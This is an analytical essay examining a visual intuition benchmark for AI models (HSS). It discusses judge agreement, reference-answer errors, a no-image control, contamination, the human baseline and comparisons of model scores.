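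Any two judges gave the same verdict on more than 95% of replies and criteria. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, so Guo and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *pₑ*)/(1 − *pₑ*)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of verdicts on which two judges agree, and *pₑ* is the share on which they would agree if each passed replies at random at its usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this test the judges passed roughly 38% of replies, so by chance they would agree on about 0.38² + 0.62², or 53%. They actually agreed on 97%, which gives a kappa of about 0.94. The reported values range from 0.914 to 0.946.

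The check covers 2,620 replies and 3,780 criteria, or 524 tasks and 756 criteria per model. The release has slightly fewer, with 522 tasks and 723 criteria, so Guo and colleagues may have run the check on an earlier version. Two extra tasks would hardly change the agreement figures.

Language models sometimes favor their own writing, which would be a problem here because the main judge, Claude Opus 5, is also one of the models being tested. Across all five models, it gave scores 1.1 points higher than the average of the other judges. That gap was 0.44 points smaller for its own replies and 1.09 points larger for those of Claude Fable 5, which is from the same company. Guo and colleagues conclude that they found no detectable self-preference, but note that this does not prove there is none. HSS also leaves little room for self-preference, because most replies are short and the judge is given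 the correct answer.

### Judges and human graders

Agreement between the judges shows that they apply the rubrics consistently, but not that the reference answers are right. All three judges had the same reference answers, were told to trust them, and saw none of the pictures. If the reference answer is that a falling light bulb lands behind a man, when it would actually land on his head, judges who follow the rubric perfectly will all fail the models that answer correctly.

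Even when applying a rubric, AI judges can agree with one another for reasons that people don't share. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models grade news summaries, medical conversations and chat replies. They then had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most. For the summaries, this raised the judges' agreement with one another by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa for groups of raters, but did not detectably change their agreement with human experts.

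Other comparisons are more encouraging. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) compares three models with three experienced analysts on 4,052 rubric judgments of financial reports. In the 2,867 clear cases, where the models all agreed with one another and so did the analysts, the two groups reached the same verdict 98.7% of the time. Over all the judgments, the average kappa between a model and an analyst was 0.694, a little higher than the 0.622 between two analysts.

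In other studies, agreement between model judges and humans varies with the material. In *LexRubric* (2026), a model and legal experts agreed on 79% of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.589. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the figures were 89% and 0.76. HSS replies are shorter than a legal opinion and easier to compare with a key, so the HSS judge may do better than the one in *LexRubric*.

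Even if the grader got 10% of its verdicts wrong, each time by rejecting a correct reply, fixing those errors would raise GPT-6 Astra's score by only 10 points.

Guo and colleagues report no comparison between their judge and human graders. *SWE Atlas* (2026), the paper for a coding benchmark on the Scale Labs site, describes such a comparison, using 200 rubric gradings by people and by three judge models. Grading a similar sample for HSS would take little work.

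In their limitations, Guo and colleagues say that an "oracle condition", in which the judge should score the human reference answers as correct, helps to limit the possible effect of judge errors, but they give no result for it. The idea is to submit each reference answer as if it were a model's reply. A sound judge with a sound rubric should pass them all, so any failure would reveal a fault in the judge or the rubric. The test could not detect wrong reference answers or a judge that passes bad replies.

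### Errors in the reference answers

Audits of other benchmarks have found many wrong answers. The Decoder reported that the research organisation FutureHouse found incorrect or misleading answers in about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where expert reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. A manual audit of 2,800 questions in *SAFIRE* (2026), a benchmark about images of fire and smoke, found errors in 12.9%. Models scored 1.3 to 5.4 points higher on the corrected questions than on the full benchmark, and their ranking stayed broadly the same.

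HSS had more review than Humanity's Last Exam, and its questions need no specialist knowledge to check. The human score of 93.1% also puts a rough limit on the number of wrong reference answers. Participants would usually lose the point on any question where most people would reject the reference answer, so there cannot be many such questions, provided that the participants worked independently of the authors. The limit does not cover pictures that mislead most people in the same way, like the delicately balanced tower in Battaglia and colleagues' experiment.

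Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts flawed questions into those with ambiguous wording, wrong answers or faulty grading. Some of the failures that Guo and colleagues print as examples may involve such flaws. One question shows a robot lying upside down and asks what would have to happen to the object for it to move by itself. The reference answer is that someone must turn it over. GPT-6 Sol replied that the robot needed power and a program to drive its motors. The model probably missed the robot's position, but its reply is true, and the question does not rule it out.

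The shelf question has a different weakness, because its reference answer mentions moving the other books but the question does not. GPT-6 Astra replied that the light blue book stands almost against the separator and leaves too little room. That may well be right for the question as the annotator worded it.

The painted traveller task is hard to grade because a judge that cannot see the painting cannot tell whether "the lower-left side" is a loose description of the correct place on the bottom edge. *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that between 28% and 48% of the errors recorded for four models on one visual benchmark were acceptable answers that the official grader had rejected. The HSS judge compares meanings, which should prevent most such cases.

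Outsiders could look for bad reference answers by starting with the tasks that every model fails. *MMGist* (2026) describes a similar procedure, in which software flags questions if all 12 models score zero or most models agree on an answer other than the official one. Five models then review the flagged questions, and human experts examine whatever still looks wrong. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), a revised benchmark of questions about documents, likewise searched for errors among questions that one system had answered confidently and got wrong.

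Agreement among models cannot establish which answer is correct, though. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) examined MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. On 134 of them, all the readable model answers agreed with each other but differed from the official answer. But models tend to make the same mistakes. When two of the three models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions.

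The same ambiguity affects the six questions in Elorian's announcement, where all three models gave the same answers and were marked wrong. The models may share a weakness, or the reference answers may be mistaken, and only people looking at the pictures can tell which. No outside group appears to have published such an audit of HSS yet.

### The test without pictures

Some questions in visual benchmarks can be answered without the images. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) notes that, with the images removed, GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a popular university-level benchmark. To test HSS for this, Guo and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on all 522 tasks without the images and videos. In this blind control, its score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%. It passed 67 tasks at least once in three attempts, but only four of them every time.

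Guo and colleagues attribute the remaining passes mainly to lucky guesses on questions with two possible answers. One is whether a rower passed in front of or behind another boat. The blind model correctly chose "behind", then changed its answer on the other two attempts. Another is which side of a player a puck passed on. The blind model got it right once, while the same model with the video got it wrong every time. A few questions contain strong hints. For one that mentions rescue workers and a muddy channel, the model guessed a flash flood and invented uprooted trees and broken logs as evidence.

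The numbers roughly fit this explanation. Three random guesses on a two-way question have a 7/8 chance of including at least one right answer and a 1/8 chance of all being right. To pass 67 questions at least once, the model would have to guess on about 77, and it would then pass about ten of them every time. It actually passed four every time, so it may have declined to answer on some attempts.

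Guo and colleagues say that they changed nothing except the media, but the blind prompt they print includes an instruction not to guess and to say honestly when there is not enough information. This gave the model a reason to decline, and a refusal counts as a failure. The 6.6% therefore reflects the model's willingness to guess as well as its chances of guessing correctly, and the model would probably score higher if it guessed on every question.

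Models differ greatly in how often they answer without an image. When Degtiarev and colleagues removed the images from MMStar, the share of replies with no readable answer rose from 10.3% to 67.5% for GPT-5 nano, but only from zero to 1.1% for Ristretto, a small open model. Vision models in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) also tended to abstain when an image was absent. The prompts in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) avoid this problem by requiring the model to pick an option even when it has no picture.

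The exact wording of a prompt can affect accuracy in unexpected ways. *MIRAGE* (2026) tested GPT-5.1 on visual questions without the images. The model was less accurate when told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when simply asked the question. Finding out how well models can score on HSS by guessing would require trying both of these prompts alongside the cautious one.

Guo and colleagues do not say how many HSS questions have only two possible answers, so readers cannot calculate the chance score. Of the 16 failures printed as examples, five are yes-or-no questions. If that share held for the whole benchmark, and a bare yes or no were always enough to pass, guessing yes or no at random would score about 16%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the examples are not a random sample and some rubrics require more than a yes or no. Still, 16% is far below GPT-6 Astra's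 score with the pictures, so the conclusion that the pictures matter seems sound.

Guessing will never produce a high score on the benchmark as a whole, but it can pass many individual questions. Elorian writes that "a model can't pass by guessing", because a reply must meet every point on the rubric. But most rubrics have only one point, and on a two-way question a guess will meet it about half the time. Models that can see the picture also guess when they are unsure, so lucky guesses probably account for some of every score on the leaderboard, and for a larger part of a score of 21% than of one above 50%.

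### Public questions and contamination

A model may do well on a benchmark because its training data included the questions or the answers, a problem known as contamination. The images and clips in HSS come from the public web, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some models may have been trained on them. They argue that this matters less than it seems, because annotators wrote the questions specially for HSS. Training on Paul Bril's landscape, for example, would not reveal how the traveller entered it. For a film, however, the answer could be revealed if the training data also included a plot summary that mentions the dropped handkerchief.

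Publication creates a larger risk for future models. Anyone can now download the questions, and the paper prints some of them with their reference answers. A developer could train on them deliberately, or a program that collects web pages for training could pick them up by accident. Training could raise a model's score even if the model doesn't memorise individual answers. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* describes training a model on part of a benchmark's text, without any images, and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, this raised the model's score by 17.9 points because the questions followed patterns it could learn. If "no" is usually the right answer to HSS questions about whether someone could reach something, a model could learn that too.

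Other benchmarks keep more of their questions private. Scale planned to keep VISTA private until models improved significantly, and Kelly and colleagues released only about 20% of their questions. Scale Labs allows a model on its leaderboards only the first time its maker encounters the questions, but this rule is hard to enforce for a public dataset. According to the research group Epoch AI, Scale's leaderboard for EnigmaEval, a puzzle benchmark, has a contamination warning on models that Scale tested after the benchmark's release. Later HSS scores warrant the same caution, although the date of a test alone does not show that a model trained on the questions.

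Making the reference answers public also lets outsiders check them. Scale and Elorian could keep them public and still detect contamination by adding a small private set of new questions, because a model that had learned the public questions would do noticeably worse on the private ones. At the original review's acceptance rate, they would need about 660 drafts to produce 100 new tasks.

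## The human score of 93.1%

Twenty people answered the HSS questions in their own words, as the models did, and rated their confidence in each answer. They got 93.1% right, almost 40 percentage points more than GPT-6 Astra. In one short paragraph on this test, Guo and colleagues give scores for different groups of questions but few details about who the people were or how they worked. No likely flaw in the test would erase the human lead, but the exact figure is less certain, and it cannot show that people reach their answers at a glance.

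### One answer per question

The paper's percentages are consistent with one human answer per question, though it does not state how many people answered each one. Participants were sure of 459 answers and got 94.1% of them right, or 432. They were unsure of the other 63 and got 85.7% right, or 54. The total is 486 correct answers out of 522, or 93.1%. The scores for the four domains also convert to whole numbers of correct answers that add up to 486, as do the scores for images and videos.

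Guo and colleagues publish a 95% interval for every model but none for people. Wilson's formula, a standard method for proportions, supplies one:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 486/522, *n* = 522 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from 90.6% to 95.0%. In the table below, the scores and numbers of questions come from the paper, and the counts of correct answers and the intervals are calculated from them.

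| Questions | Number | Correct | Score (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 522 | 486 | 93.1 | 90.6–95.0 |
| Images | 288 | 271 | 94.1 | 90.8–96.3 |
| Videos | 234 | 215 | 91.9 | 87.7–94.7 |
| Temporal and causal dynamics | 134 | 130 | 97.0 | 92.6–98.8 |
| Physical and spatial logic | 176 | 167 | 94.9 | 90.6–97.3 |
| Social understanding | 110 | 98 | 89.1 | 81.9–93.6 |
| Abstract and contextual inference | 102 | 91 | 89.2 | 81.7–93.9 |
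| Participant sure | 459 | 432 | 94.1 | 91.6–95.9 |
| Participant unsure | 63 | 54 | 85.7 | 75.0–92.3 |

These intervals are probably too narrow because they treat all the answers as independent. If the 20 people shared the work equally, each answered about 26 questions, and one careless person could get several wrong. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per person and ρ is the correlation between results from the same person. With *m* = 26 and ρ of only 0.05, the overall interval would widen to about 89% to 96%.

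The paper also doesn't give a score for each person. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, recommends reporting the percentage of people a system outperforms. That would be difficult with HSS even if the individual scores were public, because the scores of participants who each answered 26 different questions could differ by several points through luck alone. BabyVision, a test of basic visual skills, suits such a comparison better. Its 16 adult participants each answered all 388 questions, according to *VISTA* (2026), a paper on AI in interactive worlds that is unrelated to Scale's benchmark of the same name.

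Guo and colleagues take the 85.7% accuracy on answers people were unsure of as a sign that people keep this ability even when they lack confidence in it. This fits their definition of intuition, which allows someone to be right without being able to explain why. But guessing may account for part of the score. On questions with two possible answers, people who knew 71% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 85.7%. Low confidence also doesn't show that an answer was intuitive, because someone who has reasoned carefully can still be unsure.

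### Who the participants were

The paper uses the word "annotators" for both the participants and the people who wrote the questions. It does not say whether the two groups overlapped, or whether any participant had already reviewed some of the questions. Reviewers had access to the reference answers and could have remembered them. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers not to use members of their own team as participants, and a former reviewer would have an advantage similar to a team member's.

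McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what developers should disclose when they compare a model with people. They wrote their standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, but they say that many of its points apply in other fields. The HSS paper leaves much of their list unanswered:

| What McCaslin and colleagues ask for | What the HSS paper gives |
|---|---|
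| Number of participants | 20 |
| Their qualifications | No information |
| How researchers recruited them | A data-annotation company supplied the annotators; no details about these 20 |
| Scores | Overall, and by medium, domain and confidence |
| Uncertainty in the scores | None for people |
| Differences from the models' test | The "same free-form conditions", with no further details |
| Time limit and available resources, such as internet access | No information |
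| Incentives and time actually spent | Standard rates for annotators; no times |

The standard sets a minimum requirement for each of its three criteria for human baselines, and the paper meets only the one for reporting scores. Some of the gaps are minor. Formal qualifications hardly matter for questions that any attentive adult should be able to answer, and a participant who secretly asked a chatbot would have gained little because the models did so badly. Prior exposure to the questions or unlimited time would be more serious, because either would raise the human score.

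Other benchmark makers have disclosed much more. ARC Prize is a foundation that tests whether people and AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it recruited 458 members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants had one attempt at each game and received about $130 each, plus $5 for every game they solved. *VISTA* gives the time limit as 30 minutes per game.

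ARC Prize also released 342 recordings of people playing the 25 public games, along with the number who solved each one. All ten people who tried one game solved it, while only 2 of 14 solved another. With similar data for HSS, outsiders could see which questions people found hard and whether a few participants made most of the mistakes.

### Questions selected for agreement

HSS includes a question only if reviewers agree unanimously on its answer, and this filter itself raises the human score. Suppose that half of the draft questions have a reference answer that 95% of people would give, and the other half have one that only 60% would give. People would average 77.5% on all the drafts. Three independent reviewers would all agree with the reference answer on 0.95³, or 86%, of the first half and on 0.6³, or 22%, of the second. People would average about 88% on the remaining questions, more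 than ten points higher, because most of the disputed questions had been removed.

A test of whether models share people's judgments needs some selection of this kind, and many benchmarks have had too little. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026) gave 117 people a sample of questions from nine text benchmarks, on subjects such as irony, morality and what other people believe. On average, they agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

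The human score of 93.1% is high compared with those figures, but it is weak evidence of how well people interpret scenes in general, because reviewers removed ambiguous scenes of the kind people see in everyday life. Ying and colleagues argue that benchmarks should keep some ambiguous cases, since they show whether a model is uncertain where people are. They distinguish questions whose evidence doesn't settle the answer from questions that people understand in different ways. Only the second kind is badly written, but the HSS review tends to remove both.

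### What people saw, and how long they took

The "same free-form conditions" evidently means that participants wrote their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The paper doesn't describe what they saw on their screens. Most models received video as a limited number of shrunken still frames. If participants watched the original clips, they saw continuous motion, often at a higher resolution, and perhaps could pause, replay and enlarge the video.

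In the 20-minute film about the dropped handkerchief, for example, the 500-frame limit leaves 2.4 seconds between frames. The whole fall could happen in one of those gaps, but a person watching the film would have a chance to see it.

Cowley and colleagues point out that human participants also have disadvantages: they get tired and forget things, and small screens can make details hard to see. They recommend recording what equipment people used and how long each question took. Fatigue was probably a modest problem for HSS, because an equal share of the 17.6 hours of video would be about 53 minutes per person, not counting replays.

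A fairer test would give some participants the original clips and others the frames that the models received. If the second group did much worse, the way the clips were presented would explain part of the gap on video. It cannot be the main reason for the human lead, though, because the lead is just as large on photographs. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.6% on photographs against 94.1% for people, even though models received the photographs at a much higher resolution than the video frames.

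The missing response times are a bigger problem for the claim that HSS measures intuition. Elorian writes that people draw countless conclusions from what they see "without significant thought", and the paper's abstract refers to what people infer "at a glance". The human score shows that people can answer the questions, but not how quickly. A participant may have looked at a photograph for three seconds or five minutes. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring response speed for all the abilities in their framework, because a correct answer that comes too late may be useless, for example when a self-driving car has to identify a hazard.

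Poorly matched conditions have undermined comparisons between people and machines before, usually ones that put machines ahead. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) examined such claims about natural language understanding and found no real evidence for them, but added that researchers could not claim people were ahead either without properly designed tests. That warning applies less strongly to HSS because the gap is so large. Even if strangers working under the models' exact conditions scored only 80%, they would beat GPT-6 Astra by 26 points.

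### Whose social judgments count

Guo and colleagues interpret their theory-of-mind results only as a measure of agreement with the annotators. They do not report the ages or nationalities of the question writers, reviewers or participants. If all three groups came from the same country, participants would tend to agree with reference answers that people elsewhere might reject. Burnell and colleagues would avoid this by testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education.

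In one question, the model must say who will probably be served next at a Ben & Jerry's stand. The reference answer is a bald man in glasses, because the woman in the black dress is already being served and he looks as if he is thinking about his order. To answer this, a viewer has to know how customers behave at such a stand and what someone about to order looks like. Expectations about queues and service vary from place to place, and Ying and colleagues note that cultural experience systematically affects how people fill in what they cannot observe.

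Cultural differences might also matter in some of the abstract questions, which involve conventions as well as physical changes. They should matter much less in questions about physical events, such as whether a letter falling from a shop sign would hit the stop sign below. Participants made 23 of their 36 errors on social and abstract questions, which make up only 41% of the benchmark. This is consistent with cultural differences, but the same pattern would appear if those questions were harder or less clearly worded, and nobody has compared answers from different countries.

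### The remaining 6.9%

People missed 36 questions, and the paper does not identify them or print the answers. Some of the errors were probably ordinary slips, such as confusing left and right or looking at the wrong person. Others may have come from people who understood the scene but typed a short answer that left out a reason the rubric requires. The paper describes no separate grading procedure for people, so presumably the same rules applied to them. It also gives no partial-credit score for people, which would have helped identify incomplete answers.

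The rest may come from flaws in the questions or the reference answers. In the photograph where one person's gaze breaks the pattern, the reference answer is the man looking to the right. GPT-6 Astra instead chose someone in a pom-pom hat, who it said was looking down at a phone while the others watched birds. If that description is accurate, a person could reasonably give the same answer and still lose the point. Similarly, a participant who named a likely cause for the pile of debris would be marked wrong, because the reference answer is that the picture doesn't establish the cause.

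The confidence ratings show that participants were sure of 27 of their 36 answers that were marked wrong. This doesn't establish which explanation is most common, because people can feel certain both when they overlook a detail and when they are right but the reference answer is wrong.

Guo and colleagues could learn more by giving the 36 questions to new participants. If the original errors were slips, and people make such slips on about 5% of questions, the new group should miss only about two. If it missed many more, the questions or their reference answers would probably be flawed. The result would matter more as models improve, because a model that answered a flawed question correctly would lose the point, and scores above about 93% might partly reflect how well a model had learned the benchmark's mistakes.

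## The scores of the models

GPT-6 Astra has the highest score overall, on photographs, on videos and in every domain, although Claude Opus 5.5 ties with it on abstract questions. Most models score far lower. The median of the 25 is 30.9%, and only five score above 40%. The table shows eight models and their ranks among the 25. All scores are pass@1, so a reply counts only if it meets the whole rubric.

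| Place | Model (company) | All questions (%) | Temporal | Physical | Social | Abstract | Images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | People | 93.1 | 97.0 | 94.9 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| 1 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 53.6 ± 4.1 | 58.2 | 53.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.6 | 51.1 |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 46.6 ± 3.8 | 55.2 | 45.8 | 36.4 | 47.4 | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 44.6 ± 3.8 | 44.0 | 44.9 | 34.8 | 55.6 | 51.3 | 36.5 |
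| 4 | Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 41.6 ± 3.7 | 43.3 | 37.5 | 40.0 | 48.4 | 47.2 | 34.8 |
| 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 40.8 ± 3.6 | 43.3 | 41.1 | 34.2 | 44.1 | 44.7 | 36.0 |
| 7 | Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 37.4 ± 3.5 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 25.8 | 45.8 | 44.8 | 28.2 |
| 9 | Qwen 3.8 Max (Alibaba) | 33.0 ± 3.6 | 38.1 | 35.2 | 21.0 | 34.7 | 38.3 | 26.2 |
| 17 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 25.5 ± 3.1 | 33.1 | 27.4 | 15.5 | 23.2 | 29.1 | 21.2 |

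OpenAI's models take the first two places and the last three. Version numbers are a poor guide to scores on HSS. Among the three GPT-6 models, Astra scores 53.6%, Sol 31.2% and Luna 21.0%.

The best Chinese model, Qwen 3.8 Max, is about 21 points behind GPT-6 Astra. It could take only 250 frames from a clip, half as many as Astra, which may have lowered its score on the longer videos. But it is also 17 points behind on photographs, where the frame limit makes no difference.

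### The ranking since release

On Scale Labs' *Leaderboards* page of 22 October 2026, a newer Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, ranked first with 55.4 ± 4.2. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol followed with the same scores as in the paper. Argon scored 13.8 points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best Google model in the paper, though the two may differ in size and cost.

Gemini 4 Argon may no longer be the best model on HSS, because several newer models came too late for the October ranking. *Results*, ARC Prize's table of scores on its own tests, lists Argon on 13 October, Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen over the next three days, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on 17 November.

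Argon's score also came after the questions became public, but training on them probably doesn't explain it. Argon appeared in ARC Prize's table less than a week after the release of HSS, so Google had very little time to use the questions.

### Which differences in score mean something

Argon leads GPT-6 Astra by 1.8 points, or about nine of the 522 questions. A different set of similar questions could easily reverse their order.

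The ± figures in the paper show how much a score depends on the choice of questions. Guo and colleagues calculated them with a bootstrap, in which a computer many times draws 522 questions at random from the benchmark, allowing repeats, and calculates the model's score on them. The 95% interval covers the middle 95% of these scores. It is 49.5% to 57.7% for GPT-6 Astra and, according to Scale's figures, 51.2% to 59.6% for Argon.

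To compare two models, what matters is the interval for the difference between them. If the half-widths of their intervals are *a* and *b*, the half-width for the difference is approximately

√(*a*² + *b*² − 2ρ*ab*)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two models' results across the questions. It is 0 if one model's success on a question is unrelated to the other's, and 1 if they always succeed and fail together. With *a* = 4.2, *b* = 4.1 and ρ = 0, the half-width is 5.9 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 4.1 points in Astra's favour to 7.7 in Argon's.

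In practice ρ is above zero, because some questions are harder than others for every model. This makes the comparison more precise, but with ρ = 0.5 the half-width is still 4.2 points, more than twice Argon's lead of 1.8 points. That lead would rule out a tie only if ρ exceeded 0.9. Scale could calculate ρ from its records of which questions each model got right.

The order of the top two models is clearer, and GPT-6 Astra is very probably better than GPT-6.1 Sol on questions of this kind. Astra leads by 7.0 points, and the same formula gives a half-width of 5.6 for the difference even if ρ is 0. Many readers would take the slight overlap between the two models' intervals as a sign that the order is uncertain, but the interval for the difference is the one that tests this, and it excludes 0.

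Exact places lower in the ranking mean little. Seven models, from Qwen 3.8 Max in ninth place to GPT-5.6 Sol in fifteenth, are within 3 points of one another. Asking each model the same questions more times would not reduce the uncertainty much, since most of it comes from the limited number of questions. Halving the intervals would take about four times as many questions.

The intervals also leave out some sources of error, including wrong reference answers and the strictness of the judge.

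### Photographs and videos

Of the 25 models, 23 scored lower on videos than on photographs, and the average drop across all 25 was 7.3 points. People scored only 2.2 points lower on videos. Guo and colleagues take the larger drop as a sign that the models struggle to follow long stretches of time and to find the frames that matter.

The exceptions are GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol, which did slightly better on videos. GPT-6 Sol did only 1.3 points worse. OpenAI's seven models lost an average of 1.8 points on videos, while Anthropic's six lost 8.8. Both companies' models received the same still frames, at the same rate and resolution, so the way the researchers prepared the clips cannot explain this difference.

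Scores also dropped for models that accept whole video files. Google's four models received the clips as files and lost 7.9 points on average. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which also accepts video files but has a limit of 50 frames, had the largest drop, 16.6 points. That limit may be part of the reason, but Claude Opus 5.5 had up to 500 frames and lost nearly as much, 14.8 points.

These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of video, because the videos and photographs come with different questions. Social questions, which most models find hardest, make up 35% of the video questions and only 10% of the photograph questions. Video therefore seems harder partly because more of its questions involve judging people.

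### Social understanding

Social understanding was the weakest domain for 21 of the 25 models. The models averaged 24.4% on it, compared with 34.1% across the other three domains. GPT-6 Luna scored lowest, at 9.4%, or about ten of the 110 questions.

Here too video confuses the picture, since 75% of the social questions use video, compared with 37% of the rest. The published averages allow a rough separation of the two effects. Let *v* be the change in score when a question uses video instead of a photograph, and *s* the change when it is about social understanding instead of something else. If the two effects simply add up, the averages give two equations:

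*s* + 0.376*v* = −9.7

*v* + 0.253*s* = −7.3

The first number on the right is the average drop on social questions, and 0.376 is how much more often those questions use video. Likewise, −7.3 is the average drop on videos, and 0.253 is how much more often videos come with social questions. Solving the equations gives a loss of about 5 points for video and about 8 for social content. Both losses are smaller than the average drops, but neither disappears. This assumes that the two effects add up, which may be wrong, for instance if video is especially hard for models when they have to read people's intentions.

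The figure of 21 models out of 25 is limited evidence because all the models answered the same 110 social questions. If the annotators happened to write a difficult batch, every model would score lower. People also scored lowest on social understanding, 4.6 points below their average for the other domains. Some of the models' weakness may therefore come from harder questions or more debatable reference answers.

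Three of the four exceptions are Google models. Gemini 3.8 Flash was weakest on physical questions, while Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash were weakest on abstract ones. The order means almost nothing for Gemini 3.5 Flash, because its physical, social and abstract scores are within half a point of one another. The fourth exception, GPT-5.6 Sol, was weakest on physical questions by one point.

Google's models do unusually well on social questions for their overall rank. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen 3.8 Max have nearly the same overall score, 32.6% and 33.0%, but on social questions Gemini scores 31.8% and Qwen 21.0%. A score on a domain of about 100 questions has a margin of error of roughly 8 points, so this difference could still be partly luck. But all four Gemini models score above 30% on social questions, which makes luck a less convincing explanation.

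### Models with similar totals and different strengths

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 rank second and third overall in the paper, two points apart. Sol is 11.4 points better on videos and 11.2 points better on temporal questions. Opus is 5.8 points better on photographs and 8.2 points better on abstract questions. A company could reasonably choose Sol to watch a camera feed and Opus to describe photographs, and the overall ranking would not help much with either choice.

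The models' scores differ even more on smaller groups of questions. On the 27 questions about what a person or object could reach, GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall in the paper, got 22% right (about six) in a single attempt at the highest setting. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 52% right and Claude Opus 5.5 got 59% (about 16).

Astra makes up for this in another part of the physical domain, questions about hidden objects and invisible forces, where it scored 60% and the other two models 40% each. The size of this contrast is uncertain, because there were only 27 reachability questions and a large gap could appear by chance in any of the eleven subdomains. But the contrast is evidence against a single ability lying behind the total score, since Claude Opus 5.5 can evidently answer many reachability questions that Astra cannot, despite doing worse on the benchmark as a whole.

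### From one version to the next

Guo and colleagues conclude that current ways of scaling up models have brought limited progress in intuitive visual reasoning. Their own results look more encouraging when successive versions of the same model are side by side:

| Model line | Scores of successive versions (%) | Change at each step (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 4.8: 23.5; 5: 30.5; 5.5: 44.6 | +7.0, +14.1 |
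| Claude Fable | 5: 34.5; 5.1: 40.8 | +6.3 |
| GPT Sol | 5.6: 30.0; 6: 31.2; 6.1: 46.6 | +1.2, +15.4 |
| GPT Luna | 5.6: 21.6; 6: 21.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini Flash | 3.5: 32.6; 3.6: 31.9; 3.7: 39.8; 3.8: 41.6 | −0.7, +7.9, +1.8 |
| Muse Spark | 1.2: 24.5; 1.3: 37.4 | +12.9 |

Claude Opus nearly doubled its score over two updates. Six of the ten steps in the table are gains of more than 6 points, which the choice of questions would not easily explain. The other four are too small to distinguish from no change.

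Progress is irregular, and the size of a change in version number does not predict the size of the gain. GPT Sol gained almost nothing overall from 5.6 to 6, then 15.4 points from 6 to 6.1. From 5.6 to 6, its score rose by 8.2 points on abstract questions but fell by 4.9 points on social ones.

Training on the HSS questions cannot easily explain these gains, because the developers had built all 25 models before the questions were public. Longer reasoning does not explain the two largest gains either. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 2,298 reasoning tokens per question, about 1,000 fewer than GPT-6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 used about half as many as Opus 5. The improvement must therefore have come from some change in the models themselves.

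From Opus 5 to 5.5, the score rose by 18.8 points on photographs and 8.6 on videos. From GPT-6 Sol to 6.1 Sol, the score rose more on videos, by 17.4 points, than on photographs, by 13.7. The developers may have improved different things, or the same improvement may have helped each model most where it had been weak.

These figures suggest that the gap between models and people is not a fixed limit of current methods. In October, Gemini 4 Argon was 37.7 points below the human score. The average step in the table is 6.5 points. At that rate, a gap of that size would close in about six updates, or in three if every step were as large as the biggest one.

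This arithmetic shows only that the gap is not enormous compared with recent gains. It doesn't show when the gap will close, partly because the time between updates varies and the gains may shrink. Models may have learned to answer the easier questions first, leaving those that need an ability they still lack. A new version may also bring no improvement, as happened with GPT Luna. On the other hand, the leading score can jump without steady improvement in any existing line of models, as it did when OpenAI built Astra, which scored 22.4 points more than Sol under the same version number.

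The best evidence of whether models are improving on the hardest questions would be the number of questions that no model has ever answered correctly. If that number keeps falling, newer models are answering questions that no earlier model could. If the total score rises while that number stays the same, models are mostly becoming more reliable on questions that some model could already answer.

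## What the models get wrong

To study why models fail, Guo and colleagues collected every failed first attempt by 24 of the 25 models, leaving out GPT-6.1 Sol, which was added to the comparison later. These 8,573 failures made up 68% of all first attempts. Claude Opus 5 assigned each failure a primary cause from a list of eleven. By this count, most failures come from misreading the scene or missing something in it, and only 5% come from faulty reasoning about facts the model had right.

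The study is good evidence of which questions produce which mistakes, but much weaker evidence of where inside a model those mistakes arise. This is because Claude Opus 5 labelled the answers without access to the images or videos, and different faults can produce the same wrong answer.

### Eleven causes in three families

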